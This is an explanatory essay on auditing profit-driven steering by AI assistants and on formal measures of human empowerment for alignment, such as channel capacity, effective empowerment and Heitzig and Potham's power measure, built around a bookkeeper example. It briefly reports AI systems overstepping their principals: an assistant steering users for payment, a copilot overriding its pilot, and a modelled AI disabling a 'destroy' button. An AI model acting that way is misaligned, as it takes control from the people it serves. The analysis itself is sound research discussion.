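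Payment shouldn't affect how the assistant ranks options. If it puts an invoicing program first because the program suits the bookkeeper's accounts, the program should stay first when its maker stops paying. If the program drops to fourth, payment was keeping it first. A paid option can still be the best one, so a company doesn't have to hide it. "Best" is harder to define than "paid", and a company might choose a definition that suits its own interests, so outsiders need to be able to see the criteria.

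The following checks can distinguish an assistant that merely has to put something first from one that steers people for profit:

1. **Compare the effort of accepting and refusing.** Ask people who don't know the route to do each one, and count their actions, the time they take and how many give up. Include any extra screens that try to change their minds.
2. **Test whether people understand the labels.** Ask them afterwards which suggestions someone paid for. A label should also disclose other interests, such as when the assistant suggests a partner's app or its own maker's more expensive plan.
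3. **Switch the payment on and off.** Send the assistant the same requests with and without a sponsor, and have people who don't know who paid judge which options suit the user best.
4. **Ask for the full list.** The assistant should say how it chose its suggestions and roughly what it left out, and offer a way to see the rest.
5. **Compare profitable options with costly ones.** Include a setting that makes little difference to the company's income, to show how hard its menus are in general.

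For the third check, suppose that a tester sends 1,000 requests for invoicing software when nobody has paid and another 1,000 when one program's maker has. That program comes first in 200 answers in the first set and 310 in the second, a bigger difference than chance usually produces. Outsiders can't switch off a sponsor inside ChatGPT, but they could compare answers on free accounts that have opted out of advertisements with answers on free accounts that haven't. This comparison would detect only steering that stops when someone opts out.

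The full list matters because a good comparison can undo a sponsored recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated such recommendations in twelve models. But this defence is itself hidden from people who don't know to ask for it. A designer could offer the table beside any recommendation that involves a purchase.

For the last check, a company might give 400 people one task each and five minutes to do it. The results could look like this:

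| Task | People who succeed, out of 100 | Median actions |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to a more expensive plan | 94 | 4 |
| Change the display language | 88 | 6 |
| Stop the company training on their chats | 61 | 12 |
| Cancel the plan | 52 | 17 |

In this invented example, most people can change the language, so the menus are not generally confusing. The company has made upgrading easy and cancelling hard, whether or not anyone intended it. Cancelling could reasonably take more actions than upgrading, because a confirmation screen can prevent accidental cancellations, but that screen would account for only one or two of the eleven extra actions.

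## How measures of human power count options nobody knows about

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want an AI to increase what people can do rather than guess their goals. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk of guessing with a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers that she wants door B, it opens only that one and she is stuck. A robot that tries to give her more places to go opens both B and C.

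Training an AI this way requires a measure of how much a person can do. Researchers have proposed several, and they differ widely in how they count options the person has never heard of.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can do exactly 16 things with her sales file. Each has its own request, works at once and without fail, and leaves a different result on her screen. She knows four of the requests. If the developer added 16 features without telling anyone, she would gain nothing unless she stumbled on one. If the developer instead showed her four of the 12 requests she doesn't know, she could ask for twice as many things. A measure of what she can do should stay the same when the developer adds hidden features and rise when she learns new requests.

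### Counting options

Economists who study freedom of choice try to rank sets of options by how much freedom they give. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to fall back on "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". The axioms are:

1. Any two sets with only one option each give the same freedom.
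2. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

An example with four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows why these axioms lead to counting. Having only *a* is as good as having only *b*, so adding *c* to both makes {*a*, *c*} as good as {*b*, *c*}. Having only *c* is as good as having only *d*, so adding *b* to both makes {*b*, *c*} as good as {*b*, *d*}. So {*a*, *c*} is as good as {*b*, *d*}, although the two sets share no options. The same steps work for larger sets, so sets of equal size are equally good, and the second axiom ranks bigger sets above smaller ones.

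The bookkeeper therefore scores 16 at the start and 32 after the developer adds the hidden features. If the developer shows her four more requests instead, her score stays at 16. None of the axioms involves what she knows. A more familiar objection to counting is that it gives a choice between a red car and an otherwise identical blue one the same score as a choice between a car and a train.

In *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005) point out that such rankings assume people have complete information about every option. They describe a person's situation with two sets, the options she can choose from (*A*) and the options she knows enough about (*C*). Their simplest rule counts only the options in both (|*A* ∩ *C*|). This gives the results we want. The bookkeeper scores 4 at the start, still 4 with the hidden features, and 8 after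 seeing four more requests.

Another of Arlegi and Dimitrov's rules subtracts the number of unknown options from the number of known ones. The bookkeeper would start at 4 − 12 = −8 and drop to −24 with the hidden features. This rule makes sense for what they mean by "unknown", such as an untried brand on a supermarket shelf or a job candidate without references, because the chooser can see the option and may be annoyed that she can't judge it. But a feature that the bookkeeper has never noticed can't annoy her, so the simpler rule fits her better. The subtracting rule would suit a menu crowded with names she doesn't understand.

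Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, extend the idea of a choice set to situations where the outcome depends on several people. A person's *menu* contains every outcome she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. Basteck and Lojkine study procedures in which honest reporting is always best. They prove that, under a mild condition, switching from one such procedure to another never makes her worse off, whatever anyone's preferences, if and only if her new menu always includes everything on the old one.

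This is a strong link between freedom and welfare, but it depends on her getting the item she likes best from her menu. To report her preferences over 16 results, she has to know what the results are. If she would most like a list of duplicate invoices but doesn't know she can have one, putting it on her menu doesn't help her.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to judging people's freedom by the goods they own. In Sen's *capability approach*, what matters is what people can do and be, such as getting to work or being well fed. A bicycle gets someone to work only if she can ride it, the roads are passable and local custom allows her to cycle. Sen wrote the set of lives open to a person roughly as

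*Q* = {*f*(*c*(*x*)), for any *x* in *X* and any *f* in *F*}

where *X* contains the goods she can get, *c* turns goods into their useful properties, and *F* contains the ways of using them that are open to her. An employer's ban on uploads would remove some of the bookkeeper's ways of using the assistant from *F*, even though she still had the assistant.

It is less clear whether *F* includes a use she has never thought of. She has 4 options if knowledge is one of the personal factors, as the ability to ride a bicycle is, and 16 if *F* includes anything she could manage after a minute's explanation. The first reading seems closer to Sen's purpose, but the formula allows both. The formula is also hard to turn into an objective for an AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes inspiration from Sen but avoids relying on a list of fundamental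 capabilities, because such lists are difficult to compile.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed a measure from the theory of communication that needs no such list. They treat an action as a signal that an agent sends into the world, and what it senses afterwards as the message that arrives. If *a* is the action and *s* the later state of the agent's senses, the information that *s* carries about *a* is

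*I*(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)]

where the sum covers every pair of action and result. Empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the largest value that *I*(*A*; *S*) can reach over all possible ways of choosing actions:

Empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over every distribution *p*(*a*)

Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is a choice between two distinguishable results. If the bookkeeper made each of the 16 requests equally often, every result would have a probability of 1/16 and would correspond to one request. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If she chose equally among the four requests she knows, *I*(*A*; *S*) would be 2 bits. But the definition takes the maximum over all distributions, including those in which she makes requests she has never heard of.

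Adding 16 hidden features raises her empowerment to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, while showing her four of the requests she didn't know about leaves it at 4 bits. The capacity depends only on what each action leads to, so what she knows about her actions doesn't affect it.

Channel capacity is still a better measure than a count of options. In the example with the doors, door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening them adds nothing to her empowerment. But a door hidden behind a curtain would add to it if she could fit through and it led somewhere new.

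Klyubin and colleagues considered control that people don't suspect they have. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, although the patient never perceives the result. They exclude such cases by counting only effects that reach the agent's own senses. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes the aim as measuring how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". The bookkeeper's hidden features still count because she would see the results if she made the requests, and the definition doesn't require her to know about the action beforehand.

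Counting options nobody knows about is much like Gibson's view that an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and Klyubin and colleagues say they built on Gibson. They also note that knowing more about the surroundings can increase empowerment. That point applies to someone who doesn't know what a button will do today because its effect keeps changing, but not to someone who doesn't know the button exists.

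Channel capacity is slow to calculate when there are many possible states, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a rougher measure for their experiments with people:

1. Start from the current state and simulate several sequences of random actions.
2. Record the state in which each sequence ends.
3. Calculate the variance of those final states, which is higher the more widely they are spread.
4. Multiply this by a small weight and add it to the AI's ordinary reward.

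To apply this to the bookkeeper, we have to place her 16 results on a line, say at the whole numbers from 1 to 16. The results of random requests would then have a variance of 21.25. If the hidden features added results at 17 to 32, the variance would rise to 85.25. Showing her four requests would leave the variance at 21.25, because the random requests already included them.

The variance also depends on how far apart the results are rather than how many there are. If the hidden results fell halfway between the existing ones, the variance would barely change, at 21.3. If the assistant could produce only the results at 1 and 16, the variance would be 56.25, more than twice what it is with all 16. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the variance is a coarse stand-in, and chose it because an AI can compute it quickly enough to learn alongside a person.

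### Measuring what people actually do

Vivek Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, propose *effective empowerment*. It uses the same kind of information measure but doesn't search for the best way of choosing actions. Instead, it uses the way the person really chooses them. At time *t*, it asks how much the person's action *aₜ* reveals about a later state *s*⁺, given the present state *sₜ*. It then adds up the answers over time, giving less weight to later ones:

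Effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ *I*(*aₜ*; *s*⁺ | *sₜ*), with γ between 0 and 1

To estimate this, the AI learns to predict the future twice, once given the person's action and once without it. If the action makes little difference to the prediction, the person has little influence.

For a single choice, the bookkeeper's effective empowerment is 2 bits if she uses her four requests equally often. The hidden features add nothing because she never asks for them. If the developer shows her four more requests and she then uses all eight equally often, it rises to 3 bits. Channel capacity is wrong in both cases because it counts the hidden features whether or not she knows about them.

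But this measure can't distinguish an option she doesn't know about from one she doesn't need. If she asked for totals 70% of the time and for each of her other three results 10% of the time, it would give her 1.36 bits instead of 2. If she asked only for totals, it would give her zero, even though she knew she could ask for the other three at any time. If the developer showed her four tools in March for closing the annual accounts, the measure would hardly change until she used them at the end of the year. OpenAI's usage figures have the same weakness, since they can't show why people leave an option unused.

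Vivek Myers and colleagues also connect their measure to how well people achieve their goals. They prove that, if the AI looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × (the person's average reward)

where *e* is about 2.718 and β measures how carefully the person chooses. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof assumes that the person could have any of a wide, evenly spread range of goals and that it is possible to reach every state. It also assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × the action's value). Such a person usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

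A Boltzmann-rational person can't be unaware of an action. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and the most valuable has the highest chance, even if nobody has told the person about it. Effective empowerment can account for the bookkeeper's ignorance because it is based on her behaviour. But the proof that it helps people assumes Boltzmann rationality, so it doesn't cover her.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

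Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of achieving goals. Their own measure starts from a list of goals the person might have, without guessing which ones she does have. A goal *g* is a set of states that she might want the world to be in. The AI calculates her power in two steps:

1. For each goal, work out *C*(*g*), her chance of reaching it if she wanted to, with a discount for delay. *C*(*g*) is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is γ, a number slightly below 1, times the average value of *C*(*g*) in the next state, or 0 if nothing more can happen.
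2. Square these figures, add them up and take the logarithm: power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)².

The first step relies on a *human model*, which predicts how the person would act if she had each goal. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to results she can get reliably. Two results she can get for certain add up to 2, which is 1 bit. Four results she can get half the time each add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow any exponent above 1, but they argue for 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. With 16 possible results, full control scores 4 bits, and if all the results are equally likely whatever she does, the score is −4.

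Suppose each of the bookkeeper's 16 results is a separate goal, and there is no discount because nothing takes any time. An accurate human model predicts that she will get whichever of the four results she knows how to ask for is her goal. If she wanted one of the other 12, she would ask for something else and not get the result she wanted. The sum over all 16 goals is 4, so she has 2 bits of power.

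The hidden features add 16 goals that she has no chance of reaching, so she still has 2 bits of power. One of the axioms requires that adding an unreachable goal not change a person's power. If the developer shows her four of the missing requests, the sum becomes 8 and she has 3 bits, whether or not she needs those requests this month.

| Measure | At the start | With 16 hidden features added | With four existing requests shown to her |
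|---|---|---|---|
| Number of available options | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Number of known options | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Channel capacity | 4 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
| Variance after random actions | 21.25 | 85.25 | 21.25 |
| Effective empowerment, if she uses all the requests she knows equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, with an accurate human model | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

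The measure also covers options that people find only some of the time. If there were four features that she would find half the times she wanted them, each would add ¼ to the sum, and she would have log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham prove that when the exponent is 1 and the person is fully rational, their measure is never lower than channel capacity. But in the bookkeeper's case, it is 2 bits lower. "Fully rational" in the proof means choosing whichever available action is most likely to achieve the goal, which assumes the person knows about every available action. They note that the result doesn't hold for people who make mistakes. It also doesn't hold for people who are merely uninformed.

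The list of goals can distort the score. If the developer counted a chart in each of ten colours as a separate goal, and the bookkeeper knew how to ask for all ten, her four results would become 13 and her power would rise to 3.7 bits. The red and blue cars raised the same problem. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating each possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But if the state includes the chart's colour, the ten charts will still count as ten separate goals.

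### Mistaking ignorance for noise

The figure of 2 bits depends on a human model that specifies which requests the bookkeeper doesn't know about. Heitzig and Potham's worked examples use simpler models, in which the person is either Boltzmann-rational or picks the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. In both cases, the person chooses among all the available actions.

If only one of *k* requests achieves her goal, a Boltzmann-rational bookkeeper makes the right one with probability

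*e*ᵝ / (*e*ᵝ + *k* − 1)

If β is 4, *e*ᵝ is about 54.6. With 16 requests, she has a 78% chance under the model of getting any result she might want, including the 12 she has never heard of. Her power is log₂ (16 × 0.78²), or about 3.3 bits.

Showing her four of the missing requests leaves the score at 3.3, because the score is calculated as if she would already ask for them when she wanted them. An AI that relied on this score would gain nothing by telling her. Adding the 16 hidden features raises the score to 3.7. With 32 requests, she is predicted to make more mistakes, and her chance of getting the right one falls to 64%, but the extra goals more than offset this.

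Heitzig and Potham present the falling accuracy as a strength, because it stops the AI from overwhelming people with options. They calculate that when the exponent is 2, a Boltzmann-rational person's power peaks at about *e*ᵝ − 1 options, which is about 54 in this example. The AI could therefore keep raising the bookkeeper's score by adding features that nobody tells her about, until the assistant had about 54, while she went on using the same four.

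Noise in choice differs from lack of awareness. A noisy bookkeeper knows that she can ask for a chart but sometimes asks for a total by mistake. Taking more care would help her, but telling her that charts exist wouldn't. If she doesn't know about charts, she will never ask for one, however careful she is, but a single sentence could fix that. Noise makes every goal somewhat less likely to be reached, while ignorance rules out some goals completely and doesn't affect the others.

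No value of β can reproduce this pattern of a 100% chance of four results and no chance of the other 12. If β is very high, the noisy bookkeeper can get any of the 16 results and has 4 bits. If β is zero, she picks at random and has −4 bits.

A developer might not notice the problem if the model matched the user's average success rate. Suppose the user wants each of the 16 results equally often and gets what she wants a quarter of the time. A noisy model with β of about 1.6 predicts the same success rate. But it gives her a 25% chance of getting each result when she wants it, so her power comes to log₂ (16 × 0.25²) = 0 bits instead of 2. After she has seen four more requests, her success rate doubles to 50%. If the developer then refits the model, β rises to 2.7 and her power to 2 bits, but the gain is attributed to her having become more careful. Until the developer refits the model, the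 AI can't predict that showing her a request would help.

Heitzig and Potham do intend their measure to depend on what people know. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, describes it as counting the goals that people can freely choose to reach, given their information and mental abilities. Both versions suggest a more detailed human model, in which people act partly out of habit and partly by noisy choice. That model would fit the bookkeeper's habit of typing in figures, but if she acted out of habit half the time and chose noisily the other half, it would still give her a 39% chance of making a request she had never heard of.

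The 2025 version also assumes that people expect the worst from the AI unless it has committed to something better, so an AI can increase their power by labelling its buttons properly. This covers a button whose effect people can't predict, but not a request they have never thought of. To cover that, the human model would have to leave the request out of a person's choices until something brought it to their attention. Heitzig and Potham's framework would allow this, because a person's available actions can change between states. Their 2026 paper contains proofs and analyses of simple situations but no experiments, so it doesn't test how any of these human models compares with real people.

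### What the people in the experiments could know

Du's team and Vivek Myers's team both ran experiments, mostly with simulated humans. Neither team set out to test whether an assistant would reveal a hidden option, but their simulated humans show how far the results might apply to someone like the bookkeeper.

In the 2020 study's first experiment, a simulated person moved around a grid towards a goal that the assistant couldn't see. Blocks too heavy for the person stood in the way, but the assistant could move them. When four blocks trapped the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that calculated empowerment freed the person to reach the goal in all 100 trials, taking 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two candidates was faster when one of them was right, with 100% success in 2.57 steps. But it succeeded only 55% of the time when neither was right,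 and 50% when it had to consider every square as a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then stood beside the block until time ran out.

The simulated person knew about every available move and always headed straight for the goal. The blocks took away options the person would otherwise have used, so this experiment tested removing obstacles rather than revealing options.

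The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft between two flags with a main thruster and two side thrusters. An AI copilot could override the pilot's commands but didn't know where the flags were. Du and colleagues trained some copilots with a bonus for the variance of the lander's final positions after random actions, and others without it. They tested them with simulated pilots that each had a different fault:

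| Simulated pilot | Landed alone | With an ordinary copilot | With a copilot trained on the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that took wrong actions, which is a case of noise. It also helped with the pilot that never used the main thruster, which comes closest to being unaware of an option. But that pilot followed a fixed rule and couldn't learn to use the thruster, while the copilot could fire it itself. At best, the result shows that an AI can sometimes compensate when a person never uses an option.

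Du and colleagues then tested the copilots on 20 people, who landed 33% of the time with the bonus-trained copilot and 17% with the ordinary one. The participants had already learned the controls and practised for 25 games, so they knew about all the thrusters. Their comments suggested that the bonus-trained copilot kept the lander steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover instead of landing.

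The 2024 study used harder versions of the grid, with up to ten blocks. An assistant trained on effective empowerment earned much more reward than one using the 2020 method. The study also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant helped its partner score 91.3 points, compared with 5.1 for the 2020 method and 69.3 for an assistant that moved at random. The 2020 method also did worse than random movement in the other two kitchens, though the difference was small in one of them.

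The simulated cook had learned by imitating examples of play, so it would rarely or never make a move that was missing from them, rather like someone who didn't know about the move. Such a move would then add little or nothing to the cook's effective empowerment, as it should. But the researchers didn't vary what the cook knew or check whether the assistant led it to try anything new. In their formal model, the person and the assistant also have the same view of the world, unless the developer adds the person's knowledge to the description of each state. The researchers didn't test real people, who they acknowledge may behave differently.

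In one episode, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Vivek Myers and colleagues explain that it was following the cook's lead to increase the effect of the cook's actions. An assistant that followed the bookkeeper's lead in the same way might help her total her figures faster but never mention the duplicate invoices.

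## Writing an objective that rewards options people can find

Heitzig and Potham's measure gave the bookkeeper a sensible score only when the model of the human left out the requests she didn't know about. A developer who wants an AI to point out useful options therefore has to decide whose knowledge counts, how the AI estimates what a person is aware of, how that awareness changes when the AI reveals an option, and what to do when the estimates are wrong.

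### Knowing that something works and knowing what works

A lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations, and one of them opens it. Anyone is physically able to turn the dials to that combination, but most people can't open the lock because they don't know which one it is.

In *Agents that Know How to Play*, the logicians Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) distinguish between knowing that you have a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself. *Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) uses the example of a safe, a banker who knows its code and a robber who doesn't. On their account, someone has an ability only if they know enough to identify a strategy that works and carry it out.

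If K stands for "she knows that" and ∃*a* for "there is an action *a* such that", the two kinds of knowledge differ only in the order of the symbols:

- K ∃*a* (*a* opens the safe): she knows that some combination opens it.
- ∃*a* K (*a* opens the safe): there is a particular combination that she knows opens it.

The robber has only the first kind of knowledge. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) uses the philosophical terms *de dicto* for the first kind and *de re* for the second, and points out that *de dicto* knowledge doesn't guarantee that someone can perform the action.

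*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) states a rule that explains why. A strategy has to specify the same action in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart. To the robber, a safe set to 123 looks the same as a safe set to 124, so any strategy has to enter the same combination in both cases. No single combination opens all 1,000 possible safes, so the robber has no strategy that is sure to work. The banker can tell the cases apart, and can therefore use a different combination in each.

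Channel capacity does not capture this difference. The safe ends up either open or shut, depending on the combination entered, so the banker and the robber both have a capacity of 1 bit. If the goal is to open the safe, a measure based on the chance of reaching it would score the banker at 1 and the robber, with a single attempt, at 1/1,000.

The bookkeeper knows even less than the robber, who at least knows there is a safe. From a message such as "Your assistant can do much more with spreadsheets", she would learn only that there is something to find. That can still be useful if each attempt is quick. At five seconds an attempt, the robber would need about 42 minutes on average to find the code. The bookkeeper's task is much easier if her assistant understands ordinary language, because once she knows it can find duplicate invoices, typing "find the duplicate invoices" will probably work.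 The objective should reward the AI for enabling her to make that request herself.

### Whose model of the world to use

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so the AI can give people more of it. Cannell admits that channel capacity has a problem much like the one with the lock. Some fairly short sequence of characters, typed into the internet today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By channel capacity, that money is practically yours already, even though you have no feasible way to work out what to type.

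In an online discussion of the idea, another participant asked how an AI could be told to empower people with human-level rationality instead of ideal decision-makers. Cannell replied that modelling human irrationality is generally a mistake. For example, a small child may not understand that a fence is there to stop them falling down the stairs. An AI that judged the fence by the child's understanding would count only the lost route. Cannell therefore thinks the AI should use its own, better model of the world, which predicts the fall and the options that a serious injury would take away.

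Cannell is right that the consequences of stepping off the top stair don't depend on what the child believes. But the AI also has to predict what the child will do, so it has to consider the child's beliefs. If the AI assumed that the child knew everything it knew, it would expect the child to stay away from the edge, and the fence would seem pointless. The other participant had already objected that perfectly rational people wouldn't make the simple mistakes that fences protect them from.

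The objective should therefore use the AI's knowledge to predict what each action leads to, and the person's knowledge to predict which action she takes. Heitzig and Potham already separate these into a world model and a human model. If the bookkeeper wrongly believes that attaching a file will publish it, the world model should predict that attaching it is safe, and the human model should predict that she won't do it. She therefore lacks the option until somebody corrects her. Cannell's own remedy for the cryptocurrency problem is similar, since it would count only states that an agent could realistically reach.

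An assistant with many users also has to decide how much each person's knowledge matters. Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, *I*, as

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where a larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1, the bookkeeper knows four options (2 bits) and an analyst knows 64 (6 bits). Their combined score is 1.91. Teaching the bookkeeper four more options raises it to 2.83, while teaching the analyst 64 more raises it only to 1.96. An objective that simply added up the options people know would prefer to teach the analyst.

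### Estimating awareness and how it changes

The AI can't see what the bookkeeper knows, so it has to keep an estimate for each option:

1. Start with the share of similar people who know the option, taken from an audit.
2. Adjust this for what she does.
3. Predict that she will choose only among the options she is aware of.
4. When the AI mentions an option, raise the estimate by as much as such mentions have raised awareness in trials with real people.
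5. Let the estimate fall again over time if she doesn't use the option.

Suppose that 30% of people like her know that the assistant can find duplicate invoices. She spends an afternoon looking for them by hand. People who don't know about the option always do this, and people who do know still do it 20% of the time. The probability that she knows drops to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 8%

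If she does the same next month, repeating the calculation would give less than 2%, which would be too confident. Some people who know about the option avoid it every month, perhaps because they don't trust it, so the second afternoon adds little evidence to the first. A direct test of what she knows would add much more.

Suppose half of the people who hear about an option can still use it unprompted six weeks later. Telling her would raise the AI's estimate that she can use it from 8% to 54%. With four options she can use reliably, she has 2 bits of power, and a fifth would give her log₂ 5, or about 2.32. The expected gain from telling her is therefore 0.46 × 0.32, or about 0.15 bits. If the AI were already 95% sure that she knew, the gain would be less than 0.01.

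The developer should wait several weeks after the AI mentions an option before calculating the score. Otherwise, the AI will earn rewards for reminders that people soon forget.

### How many options to reveal

The next decision is when to stop. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a Boltzmann-rational person's power peaks at a certain number of options, and the peak follows from her chance of picking the right one out of *k*:

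*C* = *e*ᵝ / (*e*ᵝ + *k* − 1)

All *k* goals have the same probability, so her power is

*I* = log₂ (*k* × *C*^ζ) = log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ *e*ᵝ − ζ log₂ (*e*ᵝ + *k* − 1)

where ζ is the exponent that favours reliable options. The first term rises with each new option, and the last one falls because she makes more mistakes. To find the peak, differentiate with respect to *k* and set the result to zero:

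1/*k* = ζ / (*e*ᵝ + *k* − 1)

Multiplying out gives *e*ᵝ + *k* − 1 = ζ*k*, and therefore

*k* = (*e*ᵝ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best number is about 19:

| Options she knows | Chance of getting the result she wants | Power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 bits | 5.32 bits |
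| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Channel capacity keeps rising with every added option. Heitzig and Potham's measure peaks at 19 options, but the person then picks the wrong one almost half the time, which most designers would think is far too often. Raising ζ to 5 would move the peak to about five options, and the person would then choose correctly 83% of the time.

The answer is also very sensitive to β. Reducing β from 4, the value in the earlier example, to 2 lowers the answer from 54 options to about 6, so a developer would have to measure how often people choose wrongly.

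The formula assumes one flat list, and grouping the options changes the result. With 25 options in a single list, she has 2.4 bits. If the designer sorts them into five groups of five, she makes two easier choices, each with an 83% chance of success, and gets what she wants 70% of the time. Her power rises to 3.6 bits, ignoring the small penalty for the extra step. This works only if she can tell which group an option belongs to. The gain suggests that the limit applies to each choice she faces, not to everything she could learn.

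### Other behaviours the measure might produce

Heitzig and Potham predict several other behaviours, with very different degrees of support:

| Predicted behaviour | Support | Main assumptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the number of options | Proved | One person whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula |
| Asking for confirmation | Formula proved, best number of requests found numerically | Two possible orders, with separate chances of a mistake each time |
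| Making binding commitments | Proved | One perfectly rational person who takes commitments seriously |
| Usually allowing people to pause it, but not to destroy it | Calculated for a simple model, partly by simulation | Fixed chances that the person presses each button |
| Following social norms | Conjectured | No formal analysis |
| Teaching skills and providing useful information | Conjectured | Described as an intuition |

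Teaching would help the bookkeeper most, but it has the weakest support. It would follow from the objective only if the model of the human could represent someone learning that an option exists.

The case for asking people to confirm their orders is easier to check. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers differ, that chance rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay. If she made mistakes only 1% of the time, obeying at once would be marginally better than asking.

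This calculation assumes that mistakes are slips, which a second question usually catches. It doesn't cover misunderstandings. If the bookkeeper thinks "Send statements" will show her a preview, she will confirm the order just as confidently as she gave it. A confirmation that states the consequence, such as "This will email 300 customers", is more likely to stop her.

The argument for commitments is that if an AI will do the same thing either way, binding itself to its plan in advance never lowers a person's chance of reaching any goal. With the commitment, she knows what the AI will do instead of having to guess, so she can plan at least as well, and usually better.

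A commitment helps only if the person knows about it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses a card game in which a player can work out which card she holds from another player's move, but only if she knows that player's strategy. The other player can't count on this unless they know that she knows the strategy. An assistant might likewise have a rule of mentioning every check that would work on an attached file. A person can conclude from its silence about other checks that none apply only if they know the rule, so the assistant shouldn't assume that someone who doesn't know it will draw that conclusion.

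The AI in the model would disable the "destroy" button under most conditions, because pressing it would permanently take away the power that the AI gives people. An objective that increases people's options overall can therefore still remove an option they may badly want.

### Training a language model to leave decisions to people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models on an objective based on effective empowerment. Their assistant suggests the next piece of a program as someone types. Its method, called Empower, aims to write the predictable parts and stop where the person has a decision to make:

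1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each next piece of the real text was.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one piece at a time, until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write everything before that point and then stop.

In the simulations, the threshold was about 80%. If the next four pieces had probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%, the product would be 92% after three pieces and 55% after four, so the assistant would learn to write three.

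Uncertainty about a person's next action is only loosely linked to empowerment. The information that the action carries about the future can't be greater than this uncertainty, so predictable text can't have much influence. But high uncertainty doesn't guarantee influence. For example, a model may be unable to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "amount", even though the name doesn't change what the program does.

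Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with larger language models playing the programmer. The table compares the share of problems solved with Empower against the best of the alternatives, which were untrained models and models trained on continuations of other lengths:

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
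| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first every time, though its two-percentage-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, but its tables show a gain of about that size for only one pairing. Across all six pairings, the average gain over the model trained on 20-token continuations is about 107%.

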